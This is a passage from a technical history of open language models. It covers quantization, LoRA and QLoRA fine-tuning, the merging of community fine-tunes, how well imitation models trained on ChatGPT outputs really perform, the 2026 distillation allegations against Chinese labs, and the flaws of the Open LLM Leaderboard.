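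All of this made LLaMA cheaper to use, so more people could experiment with it. On 21 March 2023, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak described asking a 13B version of Alpaca, running on his own machine, to explain some physics to him on a plane. ChatGPT would probably have given him a better explanation, but it required an internet connection. Later in 2023, QLoRA, a version of LoRA that works on top of 4-bit weights, brought similar savings to fine-tuning.

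Researchers use quantized models too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used public 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because the full versions did not fit in the available GPU memory.

### When the model has trillions of weights

Quantized copies of new models now appear within days. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, and by 14 July Unsloth, which makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, offered a 1.8-bit version (*Kimi K2*). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* had files to download by the next day, and Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* dates Unsloth's files to 29 July. llama.cpp took a week after the LLaMA leak, but Gerganov had to write the program first.

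Speed of this kind is little evidence of quality. K3 has a new architecture, so these files needed modified copies of llama.cpp. AtomicChat first converted the 4-bit original to 8 bits, which almost doubled its size without adding information. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 54.56 for one rival's 619 GB K3 file, against 2.58 for its own 594 GB file. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but if the rival's figure is even roughly right, some people downloaded a nearly useless model.

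Moonshot had also made the easy saving on K3 before releasing it. It trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, starting from the supervised fine-tuning stage, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*. This method, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. *QATFactory* (2026) explains that the format, MXFP4, stores a shared 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. At that rate, 2.8 trillion weights take about 1.49 TB. Some parts of the model stay at 16 bits, and the full release is 1.56 TB.

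Outsiders can therefore make K3 much smaller only by going below 4 bits, where the losses grow quickly. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* gives these measurements for the versions Unsloth made. "Agreement" is how often the small version and the original have the same most likely next token.

| Version | Size | Perplexity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 4-bit weights, repackaged | 1,560 GB | 1.46 | – |
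| "2-bit" | 861 GB | 1.74 | 90% |
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 2.58 | 79% |

The "1-bit" file averages about 1.7 bits per weight. Unsloth calls it surprisingly usable, and Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* compares it with the full model on a prompt for an animated aquarium that cracks and bursts. One prompt is weak evidence, because a version whose most likely next token differs from the full model's about one time in five could do well on a short demonstration and still go wrong in a research task that runs for hours. Nobody seems to have published a test of that.

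Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. That saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, since the next token may need different parameters. Unsloth's 1.8-bit version of Kimi K2 took 245 GB and ran at around 5 tokens per second on a machine with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory, which a determined hobbyist could buy. The smallest K3 file needs about 610 GB. Unsloth suggests running it on an Nvidia DGX Station, or a Mac Studio linked to a second machine with 128 GB, while AtomicChat says its files are for large servers and "not desktops".

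Quantization can shrink a 16-bit model by a factor of four with little harm, and by a factor of 16 at most. From LLaMA-65B to Kimi K3, the largest model in whichever family people were excited about grew by a factor of 43. Anyone with enough disk space can still download K3, but an improvement loop needs copies of the model running for days, which requires owning or renting a large server.

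## LoRA and the stacking of cheap fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a model takes much more memory than running it. LLaMA-65B occupies 130 GB at 16 bits per weight, but ordinary fine-tuning needs more than 780 GB, according to *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023). Much of the difference comes from the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, because it stores several extra numbers for every weight it trains. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits doesn't solve the problem by itself, because training changes them by amounts too small for a 4-bit number to record.

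LoRA gets around this by training far fewer numbers. The Google memo's claim that cheap updates stack depends on it.

### How LoRA works

A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W fixed and trained a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

h = Wx + BAx

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank of the update. B starts as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly like the base model.

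With r = 1 and a 3 by 3 matrix, B might be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (0.1, 0, −0.3). Their product has the rows (0.1, 0, −0.3), (0.2, 0, −0.6) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers set nine entries, but every row is a multiple of A, so the update can't change the rows independently. A higher rank allows more freedom, but Hu and colleagues at Microsoft guessed that adapting a pretrained model needs very little.

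A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in LLaMA-7B has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 update to it has 65,536 entries (2 × 8 × 4,096), which is 256 times fewer. The standard practice in early 2023 was to update two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which meant training about 4.2 million numbers for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up about 8 MB.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the size of each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. They found little or no loss of quality on older, smaller models. RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 on a set of language tests when LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters, against 86.4 when all 125 million were trained. After training, the user can add BA to W, so the model runs as fast as before, and can subtract it to recover the base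 model.

### QLoRA and Guanaco

LoRA still needs the frozen weights in memory, which for LLaMA-65B at 16 bits takes several GPUs. In May 2023, Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits for each calculation. Training passes the errors back through the frozen weights and updates only the LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits.

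Dettmers and colleagues added three refinements. Their 4-bit format spaces its 16 values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. They also quantized the weights' scaling factors, which saved about 3 GB on the 65B model. When the GPU briefly runs short of memory, the software moves the optimizer's data into the computer's ordinary memory. With these changes, the 65B model can be fine-tuned on one 48 GB GPU.

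This method did not seem to reduce quality. Across four sizes of LLaMA and two datasets, models trained this way averaged 53.1% on MMLU, compared with 53.0% for models trained with LoRA on 16-bit weights.

The team built its best-known models, the Guanaco family, by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant's crowd-sourced conversations, without reinforcement learning. Training Guanaco 65B took 24 hours on a single professional GPU, and training the 33B version took under 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory.

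The team compared Guanaco with ChatGPT on 80 prompts that LMSYS had written for Vicuna and 953 from Open Assistant. GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten. GPT-4 and paid human raters also picked the better of two answers, and the team turned those choices into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 65% of the time.

| Test | Judge | GPT-4 | Guanaco 65B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
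| Vicuna prompts, score relative to ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 114.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Vicuna prompts, Elo | Humans | 1176 | 1023 | 916 |
| Vicuna prompts, Elo | GPT-4 | 1348 | 1022 | 966 |
| Open Assistant prompts, Elo | GPT-4 | 1294 | 1008 | 1015 |

The headline figure of 99.3% is less reliable than it looks. Its margin of error is 4.4 points either way. GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first, so Guanaco scored 101.9% in one order and 96.7% in the other. Human raters ranked Guanaco 7B third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Dettmers and colleagues themselves concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

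Their MMLU results are more relevant to the memo's claim that fast iteration on small models beats size. The team fine-tuned each size of LLaMA on eight datasets.

| LLaMA size | MMLU, untuned | Guanaco | Best of the eight fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.1% | 36.6% | 44.5% |
| 13B | 46.9% | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| 33B | 57.8% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| 65B | 63.4% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

On MMLU, no fine-tuned model matched the untuned model of the next size up, and the best gain from fine-tuning shrank from 9.4 points at 7B to 0.5 at 65B. Guanaco was good at conversation but scored slightly lower than the untuned model at the three larger sizes. FLAN v2, the dataset that most improved MMLU scores, produced some of the worst chatbots. These results come from single fine-tunes, however, and the memo's argument was about stacking many. QLoRA also weakened the case for small models by making large ones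 cheap to fine-tune too.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Dettmers and colleagues found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning, but only when they attached LoRA matrices to every linear layer. The usual recipe, which attaches them to only two linear layers per transformer block, fell short, and the rank of the matrices hardly mattered. The result is relevant to stacking, which would be a poor plan if LoRA updates were always worse than full fine-tuning.

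The most systematic comparison is *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions or worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, while using only about two-thirds of the computing per step. But the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher, so anyone who reused the setting from full fine-tuning would probably have found LoRA disappointing.

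LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the add-on could store. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and says typical training text holds around 1 bit per token. By that estimate, the LLaMA-7B add-on, with 4.2 million parameters, could memorise about 8 million tokens. Meta pretrained the model on a trillion, over 100,000 times as many. This comparison is crude because learning general patterns takes less space than memorising text, but it suggests why nobody expects a LoRA to replace pretraining. LoRA also did worse in some cases when each training step used a large batch of examples, whatever the rank.

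In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. It may write thousands of tokens and get back one bit of information, whether its answer was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gives at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters.

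The company's researchers also predicted that LoRA could reproduce the result of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts, though they did not test this at that scale. LoRA would save memory, but someone would still have to pay for a large model to write 5.3 million answers.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally well yet leave a model's weight matrices with very different structures, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. Tastan et al., in *LoFT*, still saw a performance gap worth closing and proposed a version of LoRA that makes the optimizer behave more as it would in full fine-tuning. For ordinary post-training, though, a well-tuned LoRA appears to be good enough that quality is not the main objection to stacking.

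### Do independent updates add up?

The memo's mathematical point about sums of LoRA updates is correct, since 512 rank-8 updates could in principle add up to any change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. This does not show that the combined updates would improve the model.

The memo published by Patel and Ahmad proposed stacking fine-tunes, which people can do in two ways. They can work in turn, each training on top of the last person's weights, so that later work takes account of earlier work but can also overwrite it. Or they can train separately from the same base and add the results together. This suits a scattered community better because nobody has to wait, but each update is trained without the others present.

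Suppose a weight is 0.5 and would work better at 0.7. Two contributors each train an update to fix the same fault, and each update adds 0.2. Adding both moves the weight to 0.9, which is as far from 0.7 as it was before. Adding both at half strength gives 0.7. In a real model the updates also interfere indirectly, because a change in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

The simplest way to merge fine-tuned models is to average their weights. Task arithmetic, a slightly more flexible method, subtracts the base weights W₀ from each fine-tuned model's weights Wᵢ to get its update, Δᵢ, and adds the updates back in chosen proportions:

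W_merged = W₀ + λ(α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …)

Here αᵢ sets the weight of each update and λ scales the whole sum. With n models, setting λ = 1 and every αᵢ to 1/n gives a plain average. A negative αᵢ subtracts an update, which is meant to remove what the model learned from it. TIES, a more complex method, discards the smallest changes and then any whose sign is opposite to the majority's.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested this on published models in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they took 12 public fine-tunes, merged random groups of them, and ran 16 benchmarks. On average, only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model across those benchmarks. Merging two by task arithmetic was about as likely to hurt as to help. When they merged six or more, every merge beat the base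 model, and merging all 12 improved accuracy by about 1% on average.

Merging strangers' fine-tunes can produce a model better than the base, even when most of them are mediocre, but the gain is very small for 12 people's work. A larger base helped far more. Before any merging, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 56.9% and the one with 3 billion scored 50.3%. TIES gained less than plain task arithmetic, and two methods designed to keep updates from interfering made the models steadily worse as more updates were added. For Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of four or more models beat the best single fine-tune.

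These are averages over broad tests. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) examined how merging affects particular skills. They added four public LoRAs to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine.

| Version | GSM8K (word problems) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| No LoRAs added | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four LoRAs at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
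| Four LoRAs at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

Halving the strength brought word-problem scores back up, but programming scores were still almost 7 points lower than with no LoRAs. There were also few gains to combine, because none of the four LoRAs clearly helped on word problems even alone. In one search for the best proportions, the mathematics LoRA worked best on practice word problems when it was *subtracted* at half strength, but on the full tests this was no better than adding all four at half strength.

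Many public LoRAs are also defective. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 and found that only six (7.5%) passed two basic checks: that they belonged to the declared base model and that they changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. One add-on labelled as a programming aid changed the model too little to have any effect. Another, offered for Llama 3.1, had been trained on Llama 3. Including these two in a merge raised the loss on word problems from 9.2 points to 21.7, and the mismatched one caused nearly all of the increase. Some earlier reports of severe interference may therefore be the result of defective files.

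Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 LoRAs that users had made for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. Using those examples to choose and weight the LoRAs improved on the base model, but offered little beyond training a new LoRA on the same examples. Picking LoRAs at random worked about as well as picking them carefully. LoRAs filled with random numbers gave similar results, which suggests that the small benefit came from a steadying effect on training and not from anything the contributors had taught their models.

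Liu and colleagues found transfer when they built a pool of LoRAs that closely matched the target tasks. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that combining LoRAs helps with a new task only if the fine-tuning data already covered it.

Coordination seems to help as well. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports that merging independently trained standard LoRAs lowered scores by an average of 20 points across its measures, while merging a variant that limits changes to the most sensitive parts of each matrix lowered them by about 5. To benefit, contributors would have to adopt the same method before they started. Liu and colleagues mention that merging lets developers work on several branches of one model in parallel. A company working this way can require its teams to share a method, while a loose community has a harder time agreeing on one.

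### Downloads of merged models

Longpre and colleagues found that merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, with almost all of the drop in the first year, when the share fell to 1.4%. The share for models made with LoRA and similar methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8% over the same period. If merging had been a dependable way to combine everyone's improvements in one model, its share would probably have grown.

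The figures support little more than that. The number of merges could have risen while their share fell, since total downloads changed too. The sample covers only the 200 most downloaded models of each week, so it leaves out the many merges that few people used. Its image models may account for much of the rise in LoRAs, since people share LoRAs for those models to get a particular artistic style. Companies that merge models internally have no need to mention it. Downloads measure popularity, not quality or the rankings merged models reached on public leaderboards.

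### What outsiders did build on

Guanaco shows that outside developers could build on each other's data and methods without using each other's fine-tuned weights. Dettmers and colleagues trained it from Meta's base weights, using a training method from Microsoft and conversations that Open Assistant had released only the month before. They evaluated it on LMSYS's test prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, so their evaluation shared that test's weaknesses. Like the Vicuna and GPT4All teams, they did not start from another derivative's weights.

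The team then added its method to Hugging Face's widely used software library and released 32 fine-tuned models, so that others could repeat the work on whatever base model came next. LoRA weights only work with the model they were trained on, but a finding about how to train them can stay useful for several generations of models. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2023 that this was not enough. In 2025, Thinking Machines found that on newer models the other large layers, which process each token separately, mattered most, and that adding LoRA to the attention layers too brought no further benefit.

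## Instruction-tuned derivatives and the test of imitation

Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala did more than any other derivatives to convince people in 2023 that outsiders had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. All three teams fine-tuned LLaMA at least partly on text that OpenAI's models had written, then judged the result by asking people, or in Vicuna's case GPT-4, which answers were better. The Google memo's claim that the quality gap was closing rested largely on such judgments.

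### How the teams collected the answers

Taori and colleagues began with 175 human-written instructions and answers from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They showed text-davinci-003 some of these pairs as examples and had it write more, which gave them a training set of 52,000 pairs. They then trained LLaMA-7B to predict text-davinci-003's answer to each instruction, token by token. The resulting model, Alpaca, also picked up incidental habits from text-davinci-003, such as giving answers that were typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

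LMSYS trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT, after removing some poor ones and splitting those that were too long. Alpaca's examples were single questions, while these were real exchanges with follow-ups, so Vicuna learned to hold a conversation. LMSYS measured the training error only on the chatbot's side of each exchange, because otherwise the model would also have learned to write like ChatGPT's users.

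The Berkeley team that made Koala trained it on a wider mix of data. The ChatGPT material was about 30,000 cleaned ShareGPT conversations plus a public dataset that pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The team added Alpaca's examples and several public datasets, including some in which people had rated chatbot answers as good or bad. It labeled those answers good or bad during training and always prompted for good ones when testing.

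The team trained Koala-Distill on the ChatGPT material alone and Koala-All on all the data. It expected Koala-All to be better, but raters slightly preferred Koala-Distill, although *Koala* notes that the difference might not be significant. The team took this as a sign that a good chatbot could perhaps be trained entirely on a stronger model's answers, as long as the prompts resembled what users would ask.

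### What "90% of ChatGPT quality" measured

The five students who built Alpaca compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so Alpaca could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than text-davinci-003. Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca made things up more often. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

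LMSYS based its claim that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality on 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play and estimation problems. GPT-4 generated the questions and marked the answers. For each question, it scored Vicuna's answer alongside a rival model's, giving each a mark out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS then added up each model's scores.

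| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

Vicuna's 92% is the ratio of its total marks to ChatGPT's, so it doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. Untuned LLaMA, which often fails to follow instructions at all, got 513 marks, about 74% of ChatGPT's total, so fine-tuning added only about 18 percentage points.

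GPT-4's scores were also unstable. It gave the same Vicuna answers 704 points when comparing them with Alpaca's and 638 when comparing them with ChatGPT's, a 66-point difference that is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions. LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics.

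Koala had the most careful test of the three. About 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Koala-All did about as well as Alpaca on 180 prompts from Alpaca's own test set. On 180 real user queries, raters thought it was better than Alpaca nearly half the time and at least as good 70% of the time. They also rated it at least as good as ChatGPT on more than half of the prompts. The team left out programming questions because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably. That was sensible, but it removed a subject where a small model would probably struggle.

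### The same group checks its own result

In April the Koala team suggested that collecting better data might improve open models more than making them bigger. In May the whole team co-wrote *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

They fine-tuned LLaMA at 7 and 13 billion parameters and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, at 1.5 billion. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of the data came from a collection of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from the public dataset that the Koala team had used, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The collection covered many languages and included plenty of programming.

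The early results looked excellent, with about 70 crowd workers rating roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to 255 prompts as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This measure is generous because it counts ties in the model's favor. If raters call 40% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, both models are "equal or better" 70% of the time. If they call 60% a tie, a model can reach 70% while winning 10% of comparisons and losing 30%.

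The team then tested the models on MMLU, the HumanEval programming problems, and Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. The broad imitation models did no better than their base models on any of them, and sometimes did worse. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't help, but moving to a larger base model steadily raised scores. GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers also stayed roughly flat with more data and rose with the size of the base model.

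The team also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single task. Starting from ten questions in the Natural Questions validation set, it had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with answers, and fine-tuned LLaMA on those alone.

| Natural Questions score | Untuned | Broad ChatGPT data | Data made for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

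Training on the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT, while training on the broad data widened the gap by 5 points. Answer format may explain part of both effects. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model trained to reply in friendly paragraphs can lose marks for facts it knows, while a model trained on very short answers can gain marks. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drop from the broad data to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

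The gain from targeted data probably came from eliciting facts the model had already read during pretraining, since 6,000 generated questions are unlikely to have contained many of the test answers. In the QLoRA experiments, training on FLAN v2 raised test scores but produced poor chatbots, which fits this explanation.

### Why the raters missed it

Crowd workers saw fluent, well-organised answers and had neither the expertise nor the time to check them. Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitation models matched ChatGPT's style as their training data increased. For comparison, they measured how closely a second answer from ChatGPT matched its first.

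| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model had fully acquired the confident tone after 20 million tokens, and by 150 million it used lists almost exactly as often as ChatGPT did. Its factual accuracy did not improve along with its style. Asked how the reinforcement-learning method actor-critic improves on an older one, REINFORCE, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer. The imitation model copied the structure of an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong. For instance, it claimed that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action,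 when the method has no critic.

This happens because copying a style takes far less information than copying knowledge. The same tone and layout appear in nearly every training example, but a particular fact may appear only once or never. The team's largest dataset was about 1/6,700 the size of LLaMA-7B's trillion-token pretraining set, so it couldn't have contained much of the knowledge that ChatGPT had and LLaMA lacked.

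Imitation can make accuracy worse. Suppose ChatGPT correctly names the architect of a small town hall that LLaMA's training data never mentioned. Fine-tuning LLaMA on that answer is unlikely to teach it much about architects, but does teach it to give a name confidently when asked. Gudibande and colleagues therefore suggested that fine-tuning on a better model's answers may be the wrong approach when the model being trained lacks the relevant knowledge. The Koala team had already suspected in April that small models pick up a larger model's confidence before its accuracy.

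I don't think this means the raters were simply wrong, because a clear answer that stays on topic is better for everyday requests.

The imitation models followed instructions far more reliably than their base models, and they produced less toxic text as they learned to refuse some requests the way ChatGPT does. They were more useful to people who wanted help with an email, but it was wrong to treat those users' preferences as evidence that a 13B model now had ChatGPT's abilities.

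Gudibande and colleagues' conclusions about competition directly answer the Google memo. A company with a much stronger base model keeps its advantage, because cheap imitation doesn't transfer the capabilities gained in pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a freely available base model on private data is more exposed, since a competitor with an equally good base can copy its chatbot's behaviour by training on the chatbot's answers. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about fine-tuning in March.

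### Where the 2023 result may not hold

The experiments tested students of up to 13 billion parameters, and the teacher was far more capable than all of them, so the results show little about a student whose base model is nearly as good as the teacher's. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work well in that case, at least for behaviour.

Gudibande and colleagues' data was also limited to conversations that people happened to post, and most of the answers would have given conclusions with little of the working. A student model can learn more from an answer that sets out each step. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on the written reasoning of its R1 model, and they improved greatly at mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues themselves noted that they had not tried using the teacher to grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, or choosing questions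 more cleverly. ChatGPT might also have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make the gap between it and the imitation models look larger than it was.

Given these limits, the 2023 finding is fairly secure for small base models fine-tuned on a modest amount of general chat data, as Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were. It is a much weaker prediction for well-funded labs that collect millions of targeted answers for their own large base models.

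### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its model Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
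| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning |

DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It also said that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter. It sells closed models and supports US limits on chip exports to China, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened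 the case for those limits.

None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Liu (2026) added in a CNN article, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, that OpenAI had made similar accusations to a US congressional committee earlier that month, and that DeepSeek had not commented on those either.

After US accusations that Moonshot had built Kimi K3, released in July, by distilling American models, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers outside the government objected that the claims about K3 lacked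 evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

On September 8, US agencies including the FBI and the NSA added to the accusations, naming six Chinese firms that they said had systematically extracted abilities from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

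On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Alibaba's was by far the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic said these exchanges had helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude as a research assistant to build reinforcement learning environments and work on model architecture.

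Anthropic also accused Moonshot of silently passing some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers, almost 300,000 times in ten days. If that is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service at the time may have been partly testing Claude. Tests on the downloaded weights would not be affected.

### How much distillation adds

These figures measure how much the labs allegedly took, but give little indication of how much it improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise noted that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

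A rough calculation at least shows how much the scale has changed since 2023. Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were, but if they averaged 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account would total 150 million tokens, the same as the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, a thousand times more and roughly a seventh of LLaMA-7B's pretraining data. Gudibande and colleagues had written that broadly matching ChatGPT from a weak base would take a dataset far closer in size to the pretraining data, and they doubted that anyone could feasibly collect one.

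Measuring the effect of a teacher's answers properly means training the same base model with and without them and giving both versions the same tests. Gudibande and colleagues did this for LLaMA. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in reasoning, programming and work by agents, using fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but it published no scores with the claim.

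Anthropic also reports that a distilled model can gain abilities in subjects that the copied exchanges barely mention, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Broad imitation gave no such benefit in 2023. Both findings could be right. A large base model of 2026 was trained on far more text than LLaMA-13B, and learning to reason through programming problems might help it use the biology it learned from that text. A small base model would have much less to draw on, even with a very good teacher model.

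## Public leaderboards as a measure of community progress

Crowd workers had overrated Koala and its successors because the answers sounded good. Standard tests avoid this problem because a program checks the answers, so style doesn't count. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face ran the best-known ranking of open models on such tests, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested every entry on the same questions. The ranking covered thousands of derivatives as well as the base models from funded labs, so it looked like a natural measure of how fast the community was improving.

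### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The leaderboard opened in spring 2023 and ranked models by their average score on four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and TruthfulQA (questions that many people answer with a popular myth).

Within weeks, users noticed that Hugging Face's leaderboard listed LLaMA-65B at only 48.8% on MMLU, although Touvron and colleagues had reported 63.4%. Hugging Face explained the difference that June. Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation, and they used the same questions but different rules for deciding which answer the model had given. The test's original program compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, a Stanford testing suite, counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was the most likely of all possible tokens. Hugging Face used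 the Harness, from the volunteer group EleutherAI. This program compared the probabilities of the full texts of the four answers.

| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, early 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

Falcon-40B, a new model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, beat LLaMA-65B by 4 points under one evaluation program and lost by about 7 or 8 under the others. Hugging Face switched to a corrected version of the Harness. A scoring rule had lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, more than the 9.4 points that LLaMA-7B gained from the best of eight fine-tunes by Dettmers and colleagues.

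By the end of 2023, fine-tunes and merges filled the top of the ranking, many of them slight variations on the same few base models. One person could make dozens of merges in a day and submit the best. Users also reported that some models were contaminated, meaning their training data included test questions. Contamination raises a score without improving the model. A merge can inherit memorised answers from the models it combines, so people who had never seen the test data could publish a contaminated model without knowing it. Hugging Face flagged contaminated models and let visitors hide them, along with merges.

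In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard with six harder ones, including MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten answers per question instead of four, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hugging Face said that models had reached human-level scores on some of the old tests and that questions from others had appeared in popular fine-tuning datasets. It also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned zero.

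Hugging Face retired the second version of the leaderboard in March 2025, less than a year after its release, partly out of concern that ageing tests would push developers towards goals that no longer mattered.

### Selecting the best of many noisy scores

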